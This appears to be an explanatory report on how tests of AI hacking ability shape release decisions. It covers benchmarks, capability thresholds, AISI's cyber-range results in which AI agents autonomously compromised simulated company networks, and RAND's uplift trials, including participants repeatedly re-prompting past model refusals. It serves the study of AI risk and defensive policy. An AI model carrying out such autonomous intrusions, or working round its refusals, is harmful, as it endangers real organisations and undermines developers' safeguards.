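# How evidence of AI hacking ability informs decisions to release AI models

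## How hacking ability is tested and how it affects release

Offensive cyber capability is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or to carry out an attack on them in several stages. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and computer code. A developer can connect such a model to software that lets it run commands, read the results and try something else if a command doesn't work. The combination is called an "agent", and it can attack a computer, while the model alone could only give advice about attacking one. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their most advanced models for this capability before release, and in 2025 and 2026 the results began to influence who could use a model and on what terms.

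A test shows what a model can do under conditions the testers chose. The harm from a release also depends on who gets the model, what they want, how well their targets defend themselves, and what they could already do without it. A developer or government therefore has to use test results to estimate harm, and disagreements about releases are very often about how to make that estimate.

### The stages of an attack

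Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, advised its members in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to write out such a chain for each kind of attack that worries them.

An attacker usually begins by gathering information about the target, such as what software it runs and who works there. The attacker then needs a way in, which may be a vulnerability (a security flaw) or an employee who can be deceived into giving something away. To use a vulnerability, the attacker also needs an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if the people who could fix it do not know it exists. Once inside, the attacker often controls a single machine with an ordinary user's permissions, and has to gain wider permissions and move between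 machines without anyone noticing. Only then can the attacker carry out the goal of the attack, which may be to steal data, encrypt it for ransom or shut something down.

An attack can fail at any of these steps, so it matters which step a model helps with. The Forum recommends that developers look for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers most often get stuck, because help at an easy step changes little. A model that is good at every separate step may still be unable to carry out a whole attack, which also takes planning and recovery from mistakes.

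Nearly all of these skills serve defenders too. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and companies pay specialists to break into their networks to learn where they are weak. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, a news report of 5 November 2026, describes a model that OpenAI built to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high in severity. By OpenAI's count, the model also helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. A criminal could have used those findings to attack systems. OpenAI instead passed 304 critical Linux findings to the system's maintainers with proposed repairs, and Mozilla began to release fixes.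 Defenders differ from attackers in having permission, and they gain from a discovery only if the repair reaches users before an attacker makes the same discovery.

### Kinds of evidence

Developers and governments use six main kinds of evidence about AI models' hacking ability. Only the last measures harm directly, and it comes after the harm has happened.

| Kind of evidence | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
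|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle challenges ("capture the flag") | A model solves set security problems in an isolated environment | Skill at single steps; progress from one model to the next | Whether the model would cope without a clear objective |
| Exploit benchmarks | A model receives known vulnerabilities and tries to produce working exploits for them | Skill at one hard stage, in a form that others can repeat | Skill at the other stages |
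| Cyber ranges | A model attempts an attack from start to finish in a simulated computer network | Ability to join the stages together | Success against defenders who respond, if the range has none |
| Expert-led assessment | Security specialists probe a model and judge what it produces | Abilities that no fixed test would reveal | What a user without such expertise would achieve |
| Trials with human users | Some people work with a model and others with search engines or existing tools | How much the model adds to what people can do | How people unlike the participants would fare in a real attack |
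| Records of real attacks | Investigators reconstruct what attackers did | What worked against live targets | Attacks that nobody noticed; the effect of models not yet released |

Capture-the-flag challenges require a contestant to retrieve a hidden item, the "flag", to prove success. They are cheap to run, easy to score, and show changes in ability quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The later score is not a success rate for attacks outside the test, because testers tell the model exactly what to look for, while a real attacker has to work out what is worth looking for and may be wrong.

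Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a standard scoring method, have two further weaknesses. Contamination occurs when a model's training data included the tasks or information about their solutions, so a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Saturation occurs when models score so near the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The two can occur together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Using newer flaws is a sound remedy, but it works only until those flaws enter the training data of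 later models.

Comparing companies is even harder. The Forum's incomplete list of public benchmarks that its members cite has nine entries, seven of which appear in only one company's documents. Three companies cite each of the other two, but one of those, SWE-bench Verified, tests general programming rather than hacking.

Cyber ranges come closer to a real attack, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests models, used them in 2026. The Forum's main reservation is that a range may have no defenders to notice strange activity and disconnect a machine. Expert-led assessment, or red-teaming, doesn't produce a simple score but draws on the judgement of people who know what a serious attack requires. OpenAI relied on it for Astra alongside its benchmarks, and had specialists examine the model's work against a browser and an operating system with strong defences.

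Trials with human users, unlike tests of the model by itself, measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the tools otherwise available. Uplift depends on the user's skill, so a beginner may gain a lot from a model that writes mediocre exploits, while an expert may gain little even from excellent ones they could have written anyway. Records of real attacks can correct the assumptions behind the other evidence, for example when criminals use a model for a task that no tester had thought of.

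### Lower bounds, upper bounds and elicitation

If a model completes an attack in a test, it can do at least that much under those conditions, which sets a lower bound on its capability. Failed tests alone do not establish an upper bound, because the model might have succeeded with a suitable tool, a better prompt or another few hours of computing.

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability, using tools, prompts, computing budget and expert help. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by METR, which itself evaluates models, lists full elicitation as an element they share. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, commits it to testing with the most capable settings, the best supporting software then available, and a version of the model that rarely refuses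 requests on safety grounds. If OpenAI intends to publish the model's parameters, the testing should include training the model further, since anyone who downloads it could do the same.

OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation (giving a model hacking tools and tuned prompts) as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The Frontier Model Forum describes the same practice as a way to test the "upper bound" of the harm a model could cause. OpenAI's wording is safer, because elicitation methods keep improving after a test ends and far more people use a model after its release than tested it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly warns that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company put into assessing the risk.

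Tests can also overstate the risk of real attacks, because breaking into a simulated network with no defenders, or solving a puzzle with a clear objective, is easier than attacking a real target. The same result may therefore underestimate what the model can do and overestimate what an attacker could achieve with it in practice. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

According to the Forum, developers often test a model before adding safeguards to find its full ability, again afterwards to see how much of that ability users can still reach, and once more close to release. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or unauthorised action, such as training a model to refuse, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. A model with an alarming score in the first round can still be a fairly safe product if the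 safeguards hold.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Developers could instead set a limit on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more danger. They could also set a limit on risk itself, defined as the likelihood of a certain amount of damage. This is closest to what matters but the hardest to estimate. The Forum found that capability thresholds had become the usual choice for cyber risk, largely as a compromise between these two alternatives.

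OpenAI has two. A model reaches High when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the definition names two ways of doing so:

- by automating whole cyber operations, from start to finish, against "reasonably hardened targets"; or
- by automating both the search for "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" and their exploitation.

A hardened target is one whose owners have strengthened its defences. The word "including" stands before these two ways, so a model could in principle qualify by another route. The upper threshold, Critical, also has two conditions, and either is enough:

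- with tools, the model can identify and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention"; or
- with "only a high level desired goal" to start from, the model can work out and carry through "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets.

OpenAI set the High threshold because automation could multiply existing kinds of attack, and the Critical threshold for threats without a ready precedent. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have strong protections against theft and misuse. Before using one on a large scale inside the company, it must have safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions. For Critical, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Both thresholds concern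 "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A model below the High threshold can therefore still be useful to criminals who do less damage, such as ordinary thieves.

These definitions date from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But in September it restated both Critical conditions when it applied them to Astra.

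Test scores alone don't determine whether a model has crossed either threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests, after deciding which results would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and any other evidence. The group may conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it may ask for deeper study. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

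Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the Forum's table of thresholds, accurate as of January 2026, a model reaches the one for cyber, "Cyber uplift level 1", if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to bring about "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still has a Critical Capability Level for cyber. It also adds a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less extreme risks, though this tier does not yet cover cyber. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level to get a warning before a model reaches it. If a model does reach it, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable in a stated use.

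Anthropic's entry in the January 2026 table is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples are new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware and extensive, hard-to-detect network intrusions.

The Forum reported two recurring ideas in its members' documents: uplift, meaning enough help for people without much expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks, and autonomy, meaning a system's ability to carry out a whole attack without human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker, and several mention success against well-protected targets. But companies write of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift without a common measure of any of them. Amazon has in mind a moderately skilled attacker, with something like an undergraduate's knowledge of the field, while OpenAI's two definitions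 mention no skill level. The thresholds mostly leave out highly skilled groups with ample resources, which could do the most damage, although Microsoft's top level does cover them. The Forum also concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of test results should count as proof that a model has crossed a threshold.

Outside critics have raised the same points. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 text, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high, and objects that a model might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automated anything. This objection applies to the two routes named in the definition of High, though the broader phrase about removing bottlenecks might cover such a case. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that welcomes most of the April 2026 changes, criticises the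 company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

A more basic difficulty is showing that a model has *not* reached a threshold. Google DeepMind treats a model below all its levels as posing an acceptable risk for development and deployment. That judgment concerns the most the model can do, but tests establish only a lower bound on its ability. One response is to take precautions before a model is shown to have reached a threshold. *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical, some weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level.

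### What a developer can decide

The simplest option is general release, where anyone can use the model with only the ordinary restrictions. A developer that sees more danger can still release the model widely but add safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first Critical model and the most capable it had ever broadly deployed. Safeguards also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some legitimate work on closing security holes.

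Trusted access is meant to reduce that drawback by giving vetted users, usually defenders, the abilities that the developer withholds from the public. GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected members of an OpenAI programme for authorised security work, with all approved members to follow over the coming weeks. For such a release, the developer also needs evidence that the users can be trusted not to misuse the model or let others get access to it.

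A developer can also delay a model, as OpenAI did with parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. It can restrict internal use too, because a model may act without authorisation during training or testing even if nobody outside the company can access it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Developers can combine these measures. Within about a month, OpenAI delayed Astra, limited internal work on it, released it broadly with safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced cyber functions.

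Most of them are also reversible. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can close an account, tighten a classifier or withdraw the model. According to the commentary on OpenAI's framework, this is somewhat reassuring because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse. That is plausible for crimes that build up gradually, but less so for a single attack that spreads fast. It does not apply to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training produces), and the developer can neither withdraw the model nor enforce safeguards on it. Google DeepMind's framework still permits the open release of a model that has reached a critical level if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

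The decision also depends on what other developers have released. Google DeepMind reasons that a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what attackers could already do, is probably low where similar models are publicly available with few safeguards. OpenAI's policy lets it lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. This reasoning is sound for any one release, but if every developer used earlier releases to justify its own, the total risk could grow through a series of increases that each seemed small.

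To judge marginal risk, a company or government needs to know what models elsewhere can do now and what they will probably be able to do soon. In the following chapters, "situational awareness" means this knowledge. In AI safety, the phrase can also mean a model's awareness of its own circumstances, such as knowing that it is being tested, and Google DeepMind's framework uses it in that sense for one of the new tracked levels.

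## The UK network tests of 2026 and what they show

In 2026, AISI tested AI models on two cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a small company with weak defences, and a model completed it for the first time in April. Zero Energy simulates a company with much stronger defences, and on 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they finished. These results are good evidence that a model can link the stages of an attack without human help. How far the results apply to real companies depends on details of the set-up, several of which made the attack easier.

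### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a test range in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to reach the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the target as a "small, weakly defended company network", and its builders deliberately included a route to the goal. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release, was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs in April.

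A newer version of Claude Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs in May, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs. No earlier model had completed that range. The same report lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, while gentic.news lists 2 of 10. With so few runs, this discrepancy should have little effect on any conclusions.

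A small improvement in skill can produce a large change in results on a range like this. Suppose a model gets one try at each of the 32 steps, with the same chance of success every time. It would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its runs and 98.4% to finish 60%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the share of completed attacks. These figures don't describe Claude Mythos Preview, because real agents can go back and try again and some steps are much harder than others. But they show how a model can look nearly as good as its successor on separate tasks and do far worse on a complete attack.

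### Zero Energy

AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It worked with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, helped to review the security architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest account of the network, which has separate corporate, management and research sections. Each section runs its own copy of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection software monitors individual machines for malicious activity.

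Each model started on a machine that had standard security-testing tools and was connected to the network, but it had no login details for the network. It had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of a password that Windows stores, for the main administrator account in the research section. With that hash, an attacker could take administrative control of the section's Windows systems. AISI told the models the goal but gave no hints about how to reach it.

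The largest change from The Last Ones was that AISI planted no attack path. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as testing whether models can find and use a path in a network whose designers had tried to leave none. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal. This makes success more impressive, because a model cannot pass by spotting the one thing that looks like a puzzle. But if every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network was secure.

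GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September as its first model at the Critical threshold, solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The older GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several headlines used the five-hour figure, but half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took at least 15.4 hours. The costs cover use of the model at OpenAI's public prices, but not what a real attacker would spend on getting into the target,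 on failed attempts and on getting past OpenAI's safeguards. Even so, a few hundred dollars is too little to deter a criminal group.

AISI also recorded that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It is relevant to one of the two conditions in OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is that a model can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

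### What 3 of 10 and 12 of 12 can support

If a model has a fixed chance, *p*, of completing a range under set conditions, and its runs are independent, a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of *p*. An exact 95% confidence interval shows how rough the estimate is by excluding values of *p* that would make the observed result very unlikely.

Take 3 successes in 10. If *p* were about 7%, a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and this sets the lower end of the interval. If *p* were about 65%, it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and this sets the upper end. For 12 successes in 12 the upper end is 100%, and the lower end is the value at which twelve successes in a row would happen 2.5% of the time:

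*p*¹² = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

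The intervals for the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview overlap substantially. If both versions were equally able, nine successes in their twenty combined runs would still split 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version may well have been better, and its success on Cooling Tower suggests it was, but the counts on The Last Ones don't establish it. The Zero Energy results are much more certain. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would lower its interval only to 62–99.8%.

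When every run fails, the same method puts the upper end of the range for the success rate at 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of runs. That is 31% for 10 runs, 26% for 12 and still 3.6% for 100. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore do not prove that it could not solve Zero Energy. A model with a 5% chance of success per run would fail twelve times in a row 54% of the time. Even such a low success rate matters when runs are cheap, because an attacker who could afford 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Against a real company, however, each failed attempt might alert the defenders and make later attempts harder.

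All of these intervals apply only to further runs of the same model, with the same tools and budget, on the same network. The 23 successes on Zero Energy were all on one network design with one set of accidental flaws, and a model that finds one of those flaws can probably find it again. AISI therefore has a sample of only one network from which to estimate how many hardened companies a model could break into.

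Other testers' results vary enough to make this a serious limit. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, tested six AI systems on real web applications and on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. GPT-5.5 did best, but it solved only 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading through a network after a first break-in, and 16.1% of those that involved breaking into a web application. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of that model, found no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets", although AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too. The two findings need not conflict, but without a common scale for how hardened a target is, the word alone is a poor guide to which real networks are safe.

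### How the test conditions biased the result

Whether a test condition inflates or understates a result depends on what someone wants to estimate. A developer applying a capability threshold wants to know the most the model can do, while a government or company worried about harm wants to know how often an attacker using the model would succeed against real organisations. Some of AISI's conditions suit one of these estimates but distort the other.

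AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards. This is the right way to judge capability, but the results overestimate what a member of the public could do with the released product. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the released one has stricter protections against high-risk requests. The size of the overestimate depends on how well those protections work, which the tests did not measure. The figures without safeguards remain the relevant ones for anyone who steals the model or gets past its protections.

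Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no security team, human or automated, to watch for intrusions and disconnect machines. The result therefore overstates how well the models would do in real attacks, probably by a lot where the target has a good team. A median run of 15.4 hours would give such a team most of a day to notice something, although the fastest run could have fitted into one night. Some evidence also suggests that stealth has improved less than other skills. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% on tasks that involve avoiding detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy. In the networks that Liu and colleagues equipped with defences, AI systems set off decoys and left warning signs, so a model that is excellent at finding a path through a network could still be caught.

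A misconfigured router gave the models an unintended head start by letting them reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing systems. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that they began from "a position of assumed compromise", though they still had no login details. The result therefore overstates the models' ability to break in from outside. It is a fairer test of what they could do once inside, where real attackers often begin, for example after deceiving an employee. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the test, and it probably had the same head start. If it did, the head start alone cannot explain the Astra results. Real networks also contain configuration errors, and AISI's reviewers had missed this one. AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test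 starting positions outside and inside it separately.

The test had a narrow goal, recovering an administrator's password hash, which does no damage in itself. An attacker would still have to copy the research data or disable the systems, although administrative control makes both much easier. An actual criminal might also have been satisfied with less, such as files from the less protected corporate section. As in a capture-the-flag challenge, the models had the advantage of knowing exactly what counted as success.

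The effect of the network's size and age is harder to judge. A small network takes less time to map than a large one, which helps the attacker. But Zero Energy lacked some of the easiest ways into a company, because it had no real users to make mistakes and none of the old, neglected systems that real companies accumulate. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on for identity checks and security tools. Attacking cloud services takes partly different skills, so success against a network run entirely on a company's own premises is weak evidence of either success or failure against the cloud.

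Two details made the attack easier than it would be on a fully maintained network. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login credentials, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Many real companies are further behind on updates, so this gap weakens the claim that Zero Energy was hardened more than it weakens the comparison with an average business.

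The remaining conditions understate what the models can do. AISI gave them no internet access, so they could not look up documentation or download tools. AISI also noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra already scored 12 out of 12, so such changes could not raise its score, but they could make the attack faster and cheaper or bring harder networks within reach. They could also allow GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed where it failed. The study by Liu and colleagues gives an idea of how large such effects could be. In that study, more specific hints raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 31.7% to 46.3% inside networks and from 16.1% to 33.0% on web applications. Hints are unusually generous help because they give away information that an attacker would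 normally have to find, although an attacker who already knows the target has some of it.

AISI therefore presents its findings as the models' minimum capability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's view that the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it had reported. That is reasonable for the models themselves, but 12 of 12 is not a minimum for real attacks, where a security team or a working safeguard could bring the success rate well below 74%.

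### What the NCSC concluded for real organisations

The NCSC responded on the same day that AISI published its results. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, argues that progress in AI changes every organisation's risk calculation. Haigh called the result a significant step up, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise "any hardened organization today". He also said they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

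Haigh's positive claim was more limited. According to Help Net Security, he thought it "perhaps likely" that the latest models could already break into a proportion of company networks without human help, given the defences the NCSC usually finds in Britain. This assumes that many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, which AISI did not test. The NCSC is in a good position to judge that because it regularly deals with security failures at British organisations. If the assumption is true, his conclusion is plausible for companies that nobody is monitoring closely. Haigh did not estimate the proportion, and the test gives no basis for doing so.

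According to Diario TI, he expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. Because the models work quickly, a company that checks its security alerts only on Mondays could lose control of its network over a weekend, even if its software had recorded everything the attacker did.

Haigh advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He said they should disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, record what remains exposed and who is responsible for it, and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. They should also disconnect old systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside them. He also recommended continuous monitoring, stronger protection for administrators' accounts, passkeys (which replace passwords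 with a cryptographic key on the user's device), tested backups and rehearsals for an attack.

He acknowledged that only the urgency of the advice was new. The advice is sound even if Zero Energy greatly overstated the danger, because the same measures protect against human attackers. Withholding a model deprives defenders of a useful tool, so that decision needs a better estimate of the harm than the NCSC needed for its advice.

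### Task length, forecasts and early warning

AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need rather than the time the model takes. For this kind of measure, testers collect tasks of widely varying lengths, estimate or record how long specialists take on each, and run a model on all of them. The model usually succeeds on most short tasks and fewer long ones. Testers then fit a curve to the results to find the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 50% or 80%. The 80% length is shorter because it requires more reliable performance.

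Comparing models by release date gives a doubling time for this length. If the doubling time is *d* months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. For example, a doubling time of eight months means growth by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, while four months means a factor of eight. A forecaster who assumed eight months when the true figure was four would underestimate the length by a factor of nearly three after one year and eight after two. AISI faced this kind of problem because its estimates of the doubling time became shorter as newer models arrived. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports AISI's statement that progress in 2026 outran its forecasts even though it kept revising them upwards.

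The forecast for Zero Energy also underestimated the models. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6 Astra solved it, and was released in September, five months after Claude Mythos Preview first completed the far easier earlier range. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "a lot longer". Zero Energy took about as long to build as the models took to advance from the earlier range to this one, so AISI cannot count on having an unsolved range ready for each new generation of models.

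The length of task a model can complete has an advantage over a range as a warning, because it can rise gradually. On Zero Energy, a July model never succeeded and a September model succeeded in every completed run, with no sign in between that the change was near. Tests of separate skills would not have revealed it either. On Irregular's individual network-attack challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94%, against 100% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference most readers would have called small. As with the 32 steps of The Last Ones, small gains in reliability can add up to a very large change over a long attack.

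One remedy is to report how far each failed attempt got, which is straightforward when the builders have planned a route and can count the steps along it. Zero Energy has no planned route, which makes it a more realistic test but makes partial progress harder to measure. AISI could still record intermediate achievements, such as the first valid login or control of a first machine. Task-length measures are limited because they need tasks that the best models still fail, and tasks that take specialists weeks are expensive to create and time. Forecasts based on these measures also assume that the trend will continue, but the trend in cyber tasks did not stay constant.

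The value of the warning also depends on whose decision it is meant to inform. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before OpenAI launched it, and published the results about two weeks after the launch. It published its results for GPT-6 Astra almost three months after that model's release. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical, so the published results gave outside observers independent support for those ratings, but too late to affect either launch. The results were more useful to organisations that have to defend themselves, because these organisations had time to prepare before open-weight models gain similar abilities, which the NCSC expects to happen during 2027.

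## Estimating harm with human trials and risk models

AISI's range tests measured what a model can do by itself. To estimate the harm from releasing a model, some researchers run uplift trials, which measure how much it helps human users. Others build risk models, which calculate an expected loss from estimates of how many people would attack, how often they would try, how often they would succeed and how much each success would cost the victims. Human trials give firmer evidence than risk models, since many of the inputs to risk models are expert guesses. But the AI models tested in trials are soon out of date, while risk models can be used to estimate future harm.

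### RAND's human uplift trial

AISI commissioned RAND, a US research institute, to measure uplift among people with less than expert skill. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Some participants were novices, and others were "technical participants", including people with some background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants had access to AI models and the other half worked without AI.

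Participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each a series of questions that led them through a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, not as agents.

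The share of novices who completed the easiest chain was 18 percentage points higher with AI access. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. RAND's estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could plausibly have produced differences that large.

The models may still have helped. As an invented example with the same 18-point gap, suppose that 48% of 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 30% of 40 novices without it. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −3 to +39 points, so the result would be compatible both with no uplift and with AI more than doubling the completion rate. The trial could detect very little on the harder chains, because a model might have helped people get much further without reaching the end.

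AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If that is right, chatbots may have affected how many people attempt attacks more than how many succeed.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. These comparisons also leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, the two groups of finishers were not equally skilled, so randomisation no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

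Participants with AI used models that had safeguards in place. Half of them met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore probably underestimates what the same people could have done with the safeguards removed. It may overestimate what they could do to a real company, because no defenders responded to their attacks.

The trial's larger limit is the age and form of the models it tested. Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting a model write and run code. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened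 only when processes stopped responding.

RAND concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now carry out these attacks. The follow-up had no novices and no comparison group, so this is an inference, but a fairly strong one because the humans contributed so little. A real novice would still have to choose a target and deal with any reaction from its owners. One model also built on another's progress on the same system, which made its task easier than starting from scratch.

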